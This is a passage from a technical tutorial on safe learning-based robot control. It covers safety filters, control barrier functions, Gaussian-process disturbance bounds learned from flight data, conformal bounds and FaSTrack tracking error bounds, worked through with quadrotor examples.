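The rapid switching near the floor is called *chattering*. It happens because the filter returns control to the learner as soon as V is positive, and a learner that has not improved drives V straight back to zero. Xiao describes the same behaviour in reachability-based safe learning more generally, where the system is pushed alternately towards and away from the unsafe set.

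With an infinitely fast switch between the learner and the filter, the falling quadrotor would slide down the edge of the safe set with an average deceleration of exactly 3.5 m/s². In still air, the filter's full thrust slows the fall at 5 m/s², more than the 3.5 m/s² that the safe set assumes, so V rises and the learner regains control. The learner turns the motors off, V drops, and the filter takes over again. The filter has to be in control about 90 per cent of the time to produce the average deceleration, and about two thirds of the time to hold the vehicle in place once it has stopped near the floor.

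Meanwhile the learner gets little useful data. The algorithm in this flight was *on-policy*, which means it evaluates its current controller by what happens when the motors carry out that controller's own commands. Suppose the learner proposes zero thrust, the filter applies full thrust and the quadrotor stays up. If the algorithm attributes the outcome to the proposed command, it gets false evidence that zero thrust keeps a quadrotor in the air. If it discards the episode, it can learn only from the short intervals between overrides. Fisac and colleagues observed that this interference slowed learning in their flight.

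Akametalu and colleagues had already traced the problem to the separation of safety from learning. The learner has no information about where the safe set ends, so it may keep choosing actions that would take the system outside it. A planner can have the same difficulty. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter may reject an intermediate move the robot needs to reach its goal, and the robot may then stop for good or oscillate.

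Oh and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning under a safety filter can still be optimal. One way to understand this is to treat the filter as part of the robot's environment. The learner proposes a command, the filtered robot responds according to a fixed rule, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. But optimality describes the end of training, which a robot with a limited battery may not reach. The learner may also rely on the filter's corrections, so the engineer should leave the filter in place after training.

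### Putting safety into the objective

To reduce switching between the controllers, Akametalu and colleagues included safety measures in the score that the learner optimizes. The filter remains in place, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the learner optimizes that score. They tested the framework on a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright and on a real quadrotor.

For the vertical quadrotor, an engineer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever V is below 0.3 metres, which would encourage the learner to slow down before the filter intervenes. But Fisac's task includes hovering 0.1 metres above the floor, where V is only 0.1 metres even at rest, so the penalty would also discourage the required hovering. A smaller penalty interferes less with the task but also does less to prevent chattering. The engineer has to find a compromise by trial and error, and the filter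 is no longer completely independent of the learning algorithm.

Hu and colleagues apply a similar idea to route planning for indoor robots. Their planner searches through possible future states and uses a precomputed value function to discard those from which a collision is unavoidable. Another precomputed function guides the search by giving the shortest time in which the robot could reach the goal. In simulations and in real tests around people, the method was more efficient and safer than the baseline planners. It requires a planner that can use these functions, whereas the switching law works with any planner.

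### Correcting commands instead of replacing them

The switching law discards the learner's command completely, but Fisac and colleagues note that replacing it with the nearest command that keeps V from falling, whatever the disturbance, would be enough.

The correction makes no difference for the falling quadrotor. The calculation of V already assumes full thrust, so at the edge only full thrust keeps V from falling. The correction helps if the robot has several controls and only some of them affect the danger. If the ground vehicle is about to leave the left side of the picture, for example, the filter must set the quadrotor's sideways acceleration but can leave its forward acceleration to the learner. Fisac and colleagues nevertheless applied the full safe control κ*, because it gives the largest predicted increase in V, which is useful if the model is somewhat wrong.

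To avoid abrupt switching, the filter has to begin its corrections before the edge. *Control barrier functions* provide a standard way to do this. A barrier function B is positive inside the chosen safe set and zero on its edge, and at every state some control must satisfy

rate of change of B ≥ −γ·B

for every disturbance within the bound, where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. B can then shrink at most exponentially and never becomes negative. The filter applies the command closest to the learner's that satisfies the inequality. The value function V can serve as B, since the safe control can always keep V from falling.

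The next table shows the minimum thrust, as a fraction of full thrust, that different filters would require from the example quadrotor while it falls at 2 m/s. Hovering in still air takes 0.66.

| Margin V | Switching law | Barrier, γ = 2 per second | Barrier, γ = 10 per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 m | any thrust | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 m | any thrust | 0.88 | 0.41 |
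| 1.0 m | any thrust | 0.76 | any thrust |

The barrier removes the jump from no restriction to full thrust, but it restricts the learner even well inside the safe set. With γ = 2, the quadrotor must apply more thrust than it needs to hover even when it has a metre of margin. A larger γ gives the learner more freedom but makes the filter behave more like a switch.

Designers often use barrier functions to avoid solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, but they then need another way to find a valid barrier. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (2017) presents a method that searches for the barrier enclosing the largest safe region. This involves checking infinitely many inequalities, so the method checks samples instead, using fewer where the learned model is more certain. According to the paper, the safety guarantee still holds. The quadrotor then learns its dynamics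 within the certified region, and its flight controller uses the learned model to follow trajectories more accurately.

Barrier functions depend on the model and the measurements as much as the switching law does. In *“Provably Safe” in the Wild*, Ho, Shih and colleagues (2020) flew a quadrotor outdoors with a barrier-function controller, using cameras to estimate its position. The quadrotor failed to stay safe in 4 of 16 tests. The main causes were sudden errors in the estimated state, disturbances the design had left out, and a delay in producing the commanded acceleration.

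Another method, *learning-based model predictive control*, applies safety constraints to every command. At each step the controller optimises a short sequence of future commands, applies the first one and then plans again. It uses a fixed model to enforce these constraints and a second model, which improves with data, to predict performance. In the quadrotor experiments that Xiao reviews, this reduced overshoot by 62 per cent compared with the fixed model alone. The vehicle also remained stable when the researchers deliberately added noise to the learned model. But the safety guarantee requires a linear model, whereas reachability does not. Fisac and colleagues also object that a fixed safety model at best limits exploration and at worst fails to keep the real system safe.

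### Offering the learner only safe choices

If the learner can choose only safe commands, the robot always executes the command the learner proposes. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) calls this *pre-shielding*, "shield" being a common name for a safety filter in reinforcement learning. The alternative, *post-shielding*, adds the filter after training. The paper warns that this may harm performance, because the filter changes the actions of an agent that trained without it. Post-shielding also leaves training unprotected, so a real robot has to train in a simulator or somewhere it can fail without harm.

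The shield in that paper comes from a simplified, gridded version of the system. As the paper acknowledges, the resulting strategy is not necessarily safe for the original system, although it was statistically safe in experiments. This is a weaker assurance than the switching law gives when its assumptions hold.

*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) has the learner choose among complete feedback controllers instead of single commands. Engineers first certify a finite collection of controllers that each stabilise the quadcopter and keep it inside the same prescribed safe set. Because they all share this set, the learner can switch between them as conditions change without taking the vehicle out of it. The paper demonstrates the method on hovering, where fixed gains have to compromise between recovering quickly from a disturbance and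 holding a precise position.

This avoids overrides and misleading data, but the learner cannot outperform the best combination of controllers in the collection. It also could not start from zero gains, as Fisac's learner did, because a controller that leaves the motors off would fail certification.

### Learning from overridden commands

The shortage of data is less severe with an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from commands that another controller chose. Each override then provides a valid example of what full thrust did in a given state. The algorithm still has few results from its own commands near the edge, so it must estimate their value from experience elsewhere, and those estimates may be poor.

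Some researchers also use reinforcement learning to produce the safety controller. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* trains a performance policy on the task reward and a separate backup policy on an equation derived from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The robot trains first in simulation and then in a laboratory, where a supervisor blocks the performance policy's unsafe actions during exploration.

A learned backup policy may be wrong in some states, so it does not guarantee safety by itself. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later scheme by Hsu and colleagues that adds a check during operation. Before the robot executes the task policy's next command, the filter computes a forward reachable set. It accepts the command only if a tracking controller could afterwards keep the robot safe against every disturbance for a fixed period. This check does not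 require a table of V for the whole state space, but the robot must repeat it as it moves, and each check covers only a limited time ahead.

In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) combine a reachability filter with off-policy learning. The filter works with any off-policy algorithm and starts from an approximate model of the robot. It becomes more conservative depending on how much the local error in that model affects safety. They demonstrated it on a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, which learned in the real world with "minimal human intervention".

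With minimal intervention, a person may still have to step in, so the demonstration is weaker evidence of safety than a run with no intervention. Adaptive shielding also restricts the learner where the model is least accurate, which is often where the robot most needs data to improve the model.

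## Learning the size of the disturbances from flight data

The filters described so far need a disturbance bound before the robot moves, and the designer often has to guess it. A wide bound shrinks the safe set, but real disturbances may exceed a narrow one, which voids the safety guarantee. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, compares the choice to learning to drive. Beginners drive slowly and brake often because they are unsure of themselves and other drivers. As they learn what to expect, they can drop some of that caution without becoming less safe.

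A robot can use its own motion to learn what disturbances to expect, because any acceleration the model did not predict counts as disturbance. The bound on the disturbance can then vary with the state. A quadrotor might have a tight bound in the middle of the room, where it has flown for a minute, and a loose one near the floor, where it has no measurements yet.

### The first iterated scheme

Gillula and Tomlin learned the size of the disturbances from flight data in 2012, in the altitude experiment mentioned earlier. In their scheme, *iterated guaranteed safe online learning via reachability*, reinforcement learning tuned the altitude controller while a second algorithm fitted a model of the worst disturbance at each state. The program periodically recomputed the safe set from that model. To their knowledge, nobody in robotics had previously learned worst-case disturbances during operation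 to guarantee safety. Gillula also demonstrated the scheme on an inverted pendulum.

The scheme began with a cautious bound and tightened it as data came in. Two years later Akametalu and colleagues, including Gillula and Tomlin, objected that the scheme had no principled way to handle outliers and measurement noise, or to estimate the disturbance at states the robot had not visited. They also noted that earlier methods assumed every intermediate safe set was smaller than the true one, an assumption that often fails in practice. For example, data from ten calm seconds near the ceiling provide little information about the air near the floor, but a curve fitted to those data will still give a value there.

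### From measurements to a new safe set

Akametalu and colleagues replaced the fitted curve with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a mean and an uncertainty at every point. The uncertainty is small near measurements and grows with distance from them. Fisac and colleagues later built their general framework on the same procedure, which has four steps:

1. Measure the residuals. The program subtracts the acceleration that the model predicts from the acceleration it measures. With the illustrative motors of the earlier examples, a thrust command of 0.7 should produce an upward acceleration of 0.56 m/s². If the vehicle accelerates at only 0.10 m/s², the disturbance at that state was −0.46 m/s².
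2. Fit the Gaussian process to the residuals.
3. At each point x of the computing grid, set the disturbance bound to the interval from d̄(x) − zσ(x) to d̄(x) + zσ(x), where d̄ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.
4. Solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation again with this bound, and load the new value function and safe control into the filter.

Acceleration is hard to measure accurately. If the program computes it from successive speed readings taken 30 times per second, a typical error of 1 cm/s in each reading becomes an error of about 0.4 m/s² in acceleration. The Gaussian process accounts for this noise when weighting the measurements.

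The second step depends on a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the disturbances at two states resemble each other. For a quadrotor with height h and vertical speed v, both teams used the squared exponential kernel

k = σ_f² · exp( −½ [ (h − h′)²/ℓ_h² + (v − v′)²/ℓ_v² ] )

Here σ_f is the typical size of the disturbance, and the *length scales* ℓ_h and ℓ_v determine how far a measurement's influence extends in height and speed. The program sets these constants and the noise level to the values that make the collected data most probable, and refits them with each new batch.

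A single measurement shows how the bound behaves. Suppose σ_f is 1 m/s², ℓ_h is 0.5 metres, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², and the vehicle has measured a disturbance of −1 m/s² at a height of half a metre. At the same vertical speed, the process gives:

| Height | Mean (m/s²) | Standard deviation (m/s²) | 95% interval (m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m | −0.96 | 0.20 | −1.35 to −0.58 |
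| 1.0 m | −0.58 | 0.80 | −2.16 to 0.99 |
| 1.5 m | −0.13 | 0.99 | −2.07 to 1.81 |
| 2.5 m | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.96 to 1.96 |

Only the lower end of the interval matters for avoiding the floor, because full thrust has to overcome the strongest downward push. The lower end is slightly better than the original uniform bound of −1.5 m/s² at half a metre but worse at one metre, so this measurement alone would not enlarge the safe set much, if at all. The vehicle has to collect data over the whole range of heights and speeds it will use.

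If the disturbance has several components, each component's interval must be wider so that the box they form covers all the components together with the chosen probability. With three independent components and a target of 95 per cent, each interval must cover its component with a probability of 98.3 per cent, which raises z to 2.39.

The computation needed for fitting grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the length of a flight multiplies it by eight. Akametalu and colleagues therefore used a subset of the measured states. For models with more than a few state variables, solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equation again is usually the larger obstacle. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) look for faster ways to recompute the set in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*.

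### One sound contour is enough

A learned bound will be wrong somewhere, but it only has to hold along one contour of the value function, as Akametalu and colleagues proved in 2014.

The proof relies on the vehicle's path being continuous, which means the vehicle would have to cross the contour to get out. On the contour, the real disturbance is one that the calculation allowed for, so the safe control can keep V from falling. Deeper inside, the disturbance may be larger than the bound and push the vehicle outwards, but the safe control can still stop it at the contour. Errors in the bound outside the contour don't matter either, because the vehicle never gets there.

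Suppose the designer computed the quadrotor's safe set with a bound of ±1.5 m/s², and a fan causes a downward disturbance that exceeds this bound only at heights below half a metre. Every state with V ≥ 0.5 is at least half a metre above the floor, so the bound holds along the contour V = 0.5 and all higher ones, and a filter that takes over at V = 0.5 keeps the vehicle safe. The ordinary switching law waits until V = 0 and may act too late, because that contour extends below half a metre, where the disturbance exceeds the bound.

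The theorem does not identify which contours are sound, so the controller has to judge from its measurements whether a sound contour still lies between the vehicle and the edge of the computed safe set. It has to intervene before the vehicle crosses the last sound contour.

### Testing the bound during flight

The vehicle keeps using the old safe set while a new one is computed, which takes seconds or minutes. Both teams therefore added a faster test, *online validation*, which compares new measurements with the current disturbance bound.

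Akametalu and colleagues calculated a reliability margin, which is 1 if the measured disturbance is in the middle of the predicted interval, 0 if it is at either end, and negative if it is outside. When the margin fell to 0.1, the controller raised its switching threshold from zero to the current value of V, which confined the vehicle to a smaller region until the next model was ready. If the interval extends two standard deviations either side of the mean, a margin of 0.1 corresponds to a measurement 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. Even with a correct model, the disturbance would be at least that far from the mean at about 7 per cent of states, so the rule sometimes shrinks the region unnecessarily.

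Fisac and colleagues replaced the margin with probabilities, in a global and a local version.

#### The global test

The *global safety confidence* is the probability, given all measurements so far, that the bound holds along at least one whole contour of V between V = 0 and the vehicle's current value. If it drops to a chosen threshold, the safe controller takes over. The threshold is a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely, as long as the Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly.

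This probability is difficult to compute because a contour has infinitely many points and the disturbances at neighbouring points are related. The program has to sample some points and calculate the probability that the bound holds at all of them. If the bound holds at each of 25 points with a probability of 95 per cent, the joint probability is 95 per cent if the bound always holds at either all the points or none, and 28 per cent if the points are independent. The real value is in between, and computing it requires an integral over 25 dimensions.

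According to Fisac and colleagues, numerical methods could handle such integrals efficiently only up to about 25 dimensions. That allows, for example, only five points on each of five contours, while a contour on a 101 by 101 grid passes more than a hundred grid points. They suggested evaluating each contour separately with 25 points and using the highest result, which gives a lower bound on the confidence. This was still too slow for many robots' on-board computers.

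#### The local test

The *local safety confidence* λ is the probability that the bound holds at the vehicle's current state. For a single disturbance component it is

λ = Φ( (b₊ − m)/s ) − Φ( (b₋ − m)/s )

where b₋ and b₊ are the ends of the stored interval, m and s are the updated mean and standard deviation, and Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. The computation is almost instant. Immediately after a new safe set is ready, λ is 95 per cent everywhere, and it changes as new data move the mean:

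| Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | Probability still inside the old 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 68% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 15% |

With a threshold of 80 per cent, the safe controller would take over after a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations.

The table assumes that the standard deviation stays the same, but new data normally reduce it. If it halves while the mean shifts by one original standard deviation, 97 per cent of the probability stays inside the interval. In their flights, Fisac and colleagues ignored this reduction to keep the program simple. For any threshold above 50 per cent, ignoring it makes the filter intervene earlier than necessary, never later.

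If the bound holds at the current state, the safe control can keep V from falling there. The probability that it can do so is therefore at least λ, and usually higher, because a disturbance outside the interval may push in a harmless direction. Near the floor, for example, an unexpectedly strong updraught does no damage, so a 95 per cent interval centred on the mean gives a 97.5 per cent probability.

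Fisac and colleagues call the local test a "useful heuristic effort" because it does not show that the vehicle will stay safe afterwards. If the measured disturbance is 0.5 m/s² inside the bound and grows by 2 m/s² with each metre of descent, the bound holds for another 0.25 metres. A quadrotor falling at 1 m/s can stop within 0.14 metres, but at 2 m/s it needs 0.57 metres and will descend past that point, where the calculation no longer holds.

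### Four flights with a learned or false bound

In 2014 Akametalu and colleagues flew a quadrotor on a 60-second altitude course designed to violate the constraints. The model had a third state variable for rotor speed, because the rotors took about 0.15 seconds to respond to commands. The first run used a cautious bound on the disturbance, and the second used a bound learned from the first run's data. Five seconds into the second run, the measured disturbance came close to the edge of the learned interval, and the controller shrank the allowed region. It shrank the region several more times and kept the vehicle inside it. A third safe set, computed from the new data, was larger than the first run's and smaller than the second's.

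They then deliberately gave the vehicle a false bound, one tenth the size of the cautious bound in the first run. The vehicle hit the ground twice when flying without validation. With validation, it immediately detected the error and kept contracting its region until the vehicle reached the state it had computed to be safest. It stayed there until it had learned a better model, whose safe set was similar in size to the cautious one from the first run. The disturbance in this flight was outside the bound from the start, so the theorem's conditions did not hold and the safe controller was operating only on a best-effort basis.

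Fisac and colleagues later ran the complete procedure within a single flight. The task and the initial bound were the same as in the flight from zero gains, but the controller began with hand-tuned settings. The system collected data for 10 seconds, spent roughly 2 seconds computing a new safe set, and then adopted it. This set was too permissive because the system had too little data to estimate the disturbance near the floor well. The vehicle soon measured disturbances that repeatedly approached the edge of the interval, and the local test kept it from descending. A model based on the first 20 seconds of data produced a safe set of intermediate size. The learner then resumed the task, and the local test did not intervene again.

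The final flight was the fan test described earlier, in which a quadrotor without validation repeatedly struck the ground. This lighter vehicle followed a slow up-and-down course with a disturbance bound of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. Holding position against the airflow used some of the motors' capacity. This affected the vertical motion like an extra force, which grew stronger closer to the floor. With the local test, the vehicle detected the discrepancy as it descended, climbed away and avoided the disturbed air for the rest of the flight, even when the course led there a second time.

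The fan suited the local test because its effect increased gradually and the vehicle moved slowly. A jet of air with a sharp edge would have given less warning. The experiments were also single flights of small quadrotors in a laboratory with motion-capture cameras, so they show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

### What a 95 per cent interval does not cover

The 95 per cent applies to each state separately. A flight passes through many states, and the probability that the bound holds at all of them is lower. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, address this problem directly. Their method computes a safe set that lies entirely inside the true one with a chosen probability. It models the whole motion of the robot as a Gaussian process, without a separate physical model, and replaces the rate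 term of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation with

max over u of { ∇V·μ(x, u) − β · (standard deviation of ∇V·f at x and u) }

where μ is the mean prediction of the robot's motion f. The multiplier β has the same role as z but has to cover every state and control at once. To choose it, the program draws 1,000 random functions that are consistent with the data. For each function it finds the largest deviation from the mean anywhere on the grid, measured in standard deviations, and it sets β so that 90 per cent of these maxima fall below it.

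In a simulated system with two state variables, this gave a β of 4.73. Covering a single state and control with the same probability would take a β of 2.15. A stricter version that also covers the points between the grid points needed 6.45. The safe sets computed with 4.73 and 6.45 contained 75 and 63 per cent of the true set, respectively. If the vertical quadrotor needed a multiplier of 4.73 and the standard deviation were 0.5 m/s², it would lose 0.76 metres of height in stopping a 2 m/s fall, compared with 0.50 metres under a pointwise 95 per cent interval.

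A safe set can be correct even if the bound fails somewhere, so some of this caution is unnecessary. In the same simulation, the true motion exceeded the bound that Oh and colleagues had computed for a 50 per cent guarantee, but the safe set still contained no unsafe states.

The kernel is also an assumption, and the probabilities computed from it cannot show that it is wrong. In another simulation, Oh and colleagues recovered 92 per cent of the true safe set with a squared exponential kernel and 57 per cent with a kernel that assumes rougher functions. Both sets were safe. But if the kernel assumes a smoother disturbance than the real one, the intervals are too narrow and the computed safe set may include unsafe states. The local test offers limited protection, because the uncertainty of a Gaussian process with fixed constants depends only on where the measurements were taken. An unexpected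 value shifts the mean but does not widen the interval until the program refits the constants.

Fisac and colleagues also treat the disturbance as a fixed function of the state. This suits a persistent effect such as the error in a thrust model, but gusts make the force vary from moment to moment at the same height and speed. The Gaussian process treats this variation as measurement noise and averages it out. If gusts have a standard deviation of 1 m/s², 100 independent measurements at one state would leave an interval of only about ±0.2 m/s² around the mean, although the gusts often exceed 1 m/s². For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time to the inputs of the process so that old measurements lose influence, but this does not help with rapid gusts.

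### Other ways to learn the bound

#### Known equations with unknown constants

For many machines, engineers know the equations except for some constants, such as mass or motor strength. In *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, Liu, Cho and Choi (2026) use this knowledge instead of a kernel. From short trajectories, they compute a region that contains the unknown constants with, say, 90 per cent probability. Because the same constants apply everywhere, the resulting bound holds at all states simultaneously with that probability, including states far from the data.

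In a simulated system with six unknown constants, a single trajectory of 20 samples was enough to compute a safe set that lay inside the true one. A set computed from only the best estimate of the constants, ignoring its uncertainty, included unsafe states.

They also applied the method to a simulated lunar lander with six state variables. The results are more favourable than a designer should expect, because the initial guess for the constants was centred on their true values. On the other hand, the multiplier was 9.4 instead of 2.5, because the formula counted 72 constants when only three were unknown. The guarantee also requires the equations to have the right form, so it would not cover a fan that the engineer had left out of them.

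#### Bounds from ranked errors

*Conformal prediction* ranks past prediction errors by size and uses a high-ranking one as the bound. It needs neither a kernel nor equations for the disturbance. If the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next error has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the largest of 19 past errors.

*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) applies this to robot arms. If the designer knows how fast the disturbance can change, the safety guarantee is absolute. If the controller estimates that rate from a sliding window of recent data, the guarantee is probabilistic and requires the data to be exchangeable. A strengthening wind violates this condition because the latest error is likely to be the largest.

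Adaptive conformal methods adjust the bound after each error and do not require exchangeability, but they control only the average error rate over time. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses one to decide when a learned filter should take over. An average error rate of 5 per cent allows 50 errors in 1,000 checks. At 30 checks per second, all 50 could occur within 1.7 seconds, which is long enough for a quadrotor to hit the floor.

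*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) extends the coverage several steps ahead, which suits controllers that plan a sequence of commands. The method assumes that a safe command exists for every bound it produces. As the quadrotor example showed, a large enough bound can leave no safe state, so the designer has to check this assumption separately.

#### Updating without a new Hamilton–Jacobi solution

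Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, object that the Gaussian process framework is restricted to systems with few state variables because it has to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation again. Akametalu accepted this limit and used examples with two to four state variables. Hadjiloizou and colleagues predict the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance over the next few steps from its recent history, and set the bound at three standard deviations either side of the mean. They then check each command with *zonotopes*, symmetric shapes with flat faces that a computer can add and transform quickly. The check requires a linear approximation of the vehicle's motion.

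In the experiment, a small Crazyflie quadrotor, modelled with six state variables, flew through a laboratory canyon that became narrower and more turbulent. Over five flights with each method, the filter using the learned bound accepted an average of 63 per cent of the learner's commands in the canyon, compared with 25 per cent using a fixed worst-case bound. These figures measure how much freedom the learner had, not how safe its commands were. The learned bound assumes that disturbances are well-behaved and roughly Gaussian, and the paper excludes a sudden push by a person. The replacement controller was a standard regulator designed for undisturbed flight, so it was not proven safe under the learned bound.

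Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, compute value functions in advance for disturbances that grow at different rates. A vehicle moving through wind that varies from place to place experiences wind that varies over time. If the disturbance changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre and the drone flies at up to 3 m/s, the disturbance acting on it can change by at most 1.5 m/s² per second. In flight, the filter uses the measured disturbance and its current rate of change to select a value function, and assumes that the disturbance will keep growing at that rate up to a known maximum.

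In simulations and real quadcopter flights, the method was considerably safer than the existing methods it was compared with, with little loss of performance. The designer still has to specify the maximum disturbance and the maximum rate at which the disturbance varies in space. The vehicle also needs a region, such as open sky above a city, where it can remain safe even under the maximum disturbance.

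## Bounding the gap between a simple plan and the real vehicle

Each safe set described so far is computed for one arrangement of obstacles. If a wall appears somewhere new, the constraint set changes and the engineer has to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation again, which can take hours for a detailed vehicle model. A robot that discovers obstacles as it travels needs a planner, a program that can find a new route around the obstacles seen so far within a fraction of a second.

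Planners achieve this speed by leaving out most of the physics. Many treat the robot as a point that can change its velocity instantly, but a real vehicle needs time to accelerate, brake or tilt, and wind pushes it around. *Reachability-Aware Time Scaling for Path Tracking* (2026) points out that a vehicle with limited acceleration may be unable to follow such a path, especially near sharp turns. The vehicle can then hit an obstacle that the planned path avoids.

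Planners commonly allow for this gap by treating every obstacle as larger than it is, by a margin chosen by judgement. In *Control-Informed Constraint Adaptation in Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Racing*, Schwehn, Langmann and colleagues (2026) report that planners for autonomous racing cars assume perfect tracking and rely on conservative margins. In simulation, they adapted the margins to the tracking errors measured during the run, which cut the lap time by 1.8 seconds. But measured errors only show how far the vehicle strayed on paths it has already driven.

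For example, suppose a vehicle follows a planned point along a line against a drift of 0.1 m/s. Its controller commands an acceleration of 4 m/s² for each metre it is behind the point, minus 4 m/s² for each metre per second of its own speed. If the point moves at 0.2 m/s, the vehicle settles 0.3 metres behind it, which is within a margin of 0.4 metres. If the point moves at 0.5 m/s, the vehicle settles 0.6 metres behind, which exceeds that margin.

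FaSTrack, short for "fast and safe tracking", computes the margin together with a controller that keeps the vehicle within it. Herbert, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *FaSTrack* (2017). A longer *FaSTrack* paper by Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) extended it to more kinds of vehicle and to cases where the error keeps growing. The slow part of the computation happens once, in advance, and does not need a map.

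### A game between the plan and the vehicle

The *tracking model* describes the real vehicle in as much detail as the computation allows, and the *planning model* describes the simple motion that the planner uses:

ṡ = f(s, u, d) and ṗ = h(p, u_p)

Here, s is the vehicle's state, u is its control, and d is the disturbance, while p and u_p are the state and control of the planned point. The planning model has no disturbance because the planned point exists only in the computer. The planning model's state variables must be a subset of the vehicle's, such as position, or position and heading.

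Safety depends on where the vehicle is relative to the plan, so the next step is to subtract one state from the other:

r = Φ·(s − Q·p)

The matrix Q fills the planned point's shorter list of numbers with zeros so that the subtraction makes sense. Φ either changes nothing or rotates the axes. The engineer has to choose it so that the rate of change of r depends only on r, the two controls and the disturbance:

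ṙ = g(r, u, u_p, d)

The vehicle's absolute position then no longer appears in the problem, so one solution is valid anywhere in any building. When a car with five state variables follows a simpler planned car with three, r contains the real car's position and heading relative to the planned one, plus the real car's speed and turn rate. Because r still has five variables, the simpler planning model speeds up the planner but not the advance computation.

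FaSTrack models the problem as a pursuit game in which the vehicle follows the planned point as closely as it can, while the point and the wind act to increase the distance between them. This is a worst case, because a real planner only computes a route to the goal. A bound on the distance in this game therefore holds for every route that any planner could produce with the same planning model.

Let e(r) be the tracking error, for example the distance between vehicle and planned point. The value function of this game, W(r, T), is the largest error that occurs within the next T seconds if the vehicle plays its best and the planned point and wind do their worst. Large values are bad here, unlike those of the safety value V, so the maximum and minimum change places in the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality:

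0 = max{ e(r) − W, ∂W/∂t + min over u, max over u_p and d of ∇W·g(r, u, u_p, d) }

with W = e at the final time.

This problem is closely related to the earlier safety problem. If the constraint is to stay within a distance E of the planned point, the margin to failure is E − e and the safety value is V = E − W. An engineer who used the earlier method directly would have to guess E, compute the safe set and start again if it was empty. As Chen and colleagues point out, W gives the safe set for every E at once.

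With a longer horizon, W can only rise or stay the same. If it settles to a fixed function W∞, its lowest value, W_min, is the smallest error that the vehicle can guarantee for ever. With e measured as a distance, W_min is the *tracking error bound*. The set of relative states that achieve it is

B = { r : W∞(r) ≤ W_min }

Because a grid solution is approximate, Chen and colleagues use a level slightly above the minimum in practice.

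The planner uses only the part of B that concerns its own variables, usually position. It enlarges each obstacle by that amount and shrinks the goal region by the same amount, so that the vehicle is inside the original goal when the planned point reaches the shrunken one. At the start, the program places the planned point so that the relative state lies in B.

The tracking controller comes from the slope of W, just as the safe control came from the slope of V:

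u*(r) = the u that minimises the maximum over u_p and d of ∇W·g(r, u, u_p, d)

As with the safety filter, the computer reads this control from a stored table. The vehicle has to use it only at the edge of B. Elsewhere, the vehicle can use a controller that saves fuel or gives a smoother ride.

### Why the vehicle stays within the bound

The proof is short. Suppose the relative state is r now and r′ after t seconds of best play by both sides. Then

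W∞(r) = largest error from now on ≥ largest error from time t on = W∞(r′)

because the second maximum covers only part of the time that the first one covers. The value therefore cannot rise, and a vehicle that starts in B stays in B.

The value cannot rise even when the planned point and the wind do not act in the worst possible way. As with the layers of the safe set, a rise would contradict the value's definition, because the worst actions from the new state could then force an error above W∞(r).

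The argument applies to every level of W∞, so a vehicle that starts outside B can still keep its error from exceeding the value at its starting state. The argument also shows why the margin has to be used with the tracking controller. In *Planning, Fast and Slow*, Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues (2017) simulated a quadrotor following a plan past obstacles. They first used a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that balances tracking error against control effort, and the quadrotor left the computed bound near an obstacle. When they switched to the tracking controller and changed nothing else, it stayed within the bound.

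### Following a point along a line

For a vehicle that moves along a line, one can find the bound without a computer. Let the vehicle's acceleration be at most a in either direction, the speed of the planned point at most b, and the drift at most d. If r is the vehicle's position minus the point's, and v is the speed that the vehicle's own thrust has built up, then

ṙ = v + drift − velocity of the point, v̇ = u

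The drift and the motion of the point affect r in the same way, so together they can add any velocity up to c = b + d, to the left or right.

The worst case is a reversal. The point first runs to the right at speed b while the drift pushes the vehicle to the left. The vehicle falls further behind until its own speed v reaches c. At that moment, the point turns round and the drift changes direction. The vehicle is still moving right at speed c, and the point and the drift add another c, so the relative speed is 2c. The vehicle brakes as hard as it can, but the relative motion to the right does not stop until v has fallen to −c. This takes 2c/a seconds, and the relative distance covered is

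(2c)²/(2a) = 2c²/a

The vehicle can be on the left of the point when the turn begins and on the right when it ends. To stay within a distance E on both sides, it must fit the turn into a strip of width 2E. The smallest possible bound is therefore

E = c²/a = (b + d)²/a

No controller can achieve a smaller bound on the gap. The vehicle's speed must eventually come close to c, because otherwise the point could keep moving away and the gap would grow without limit. Once the vehicle is moving that fast, the point can reverse.

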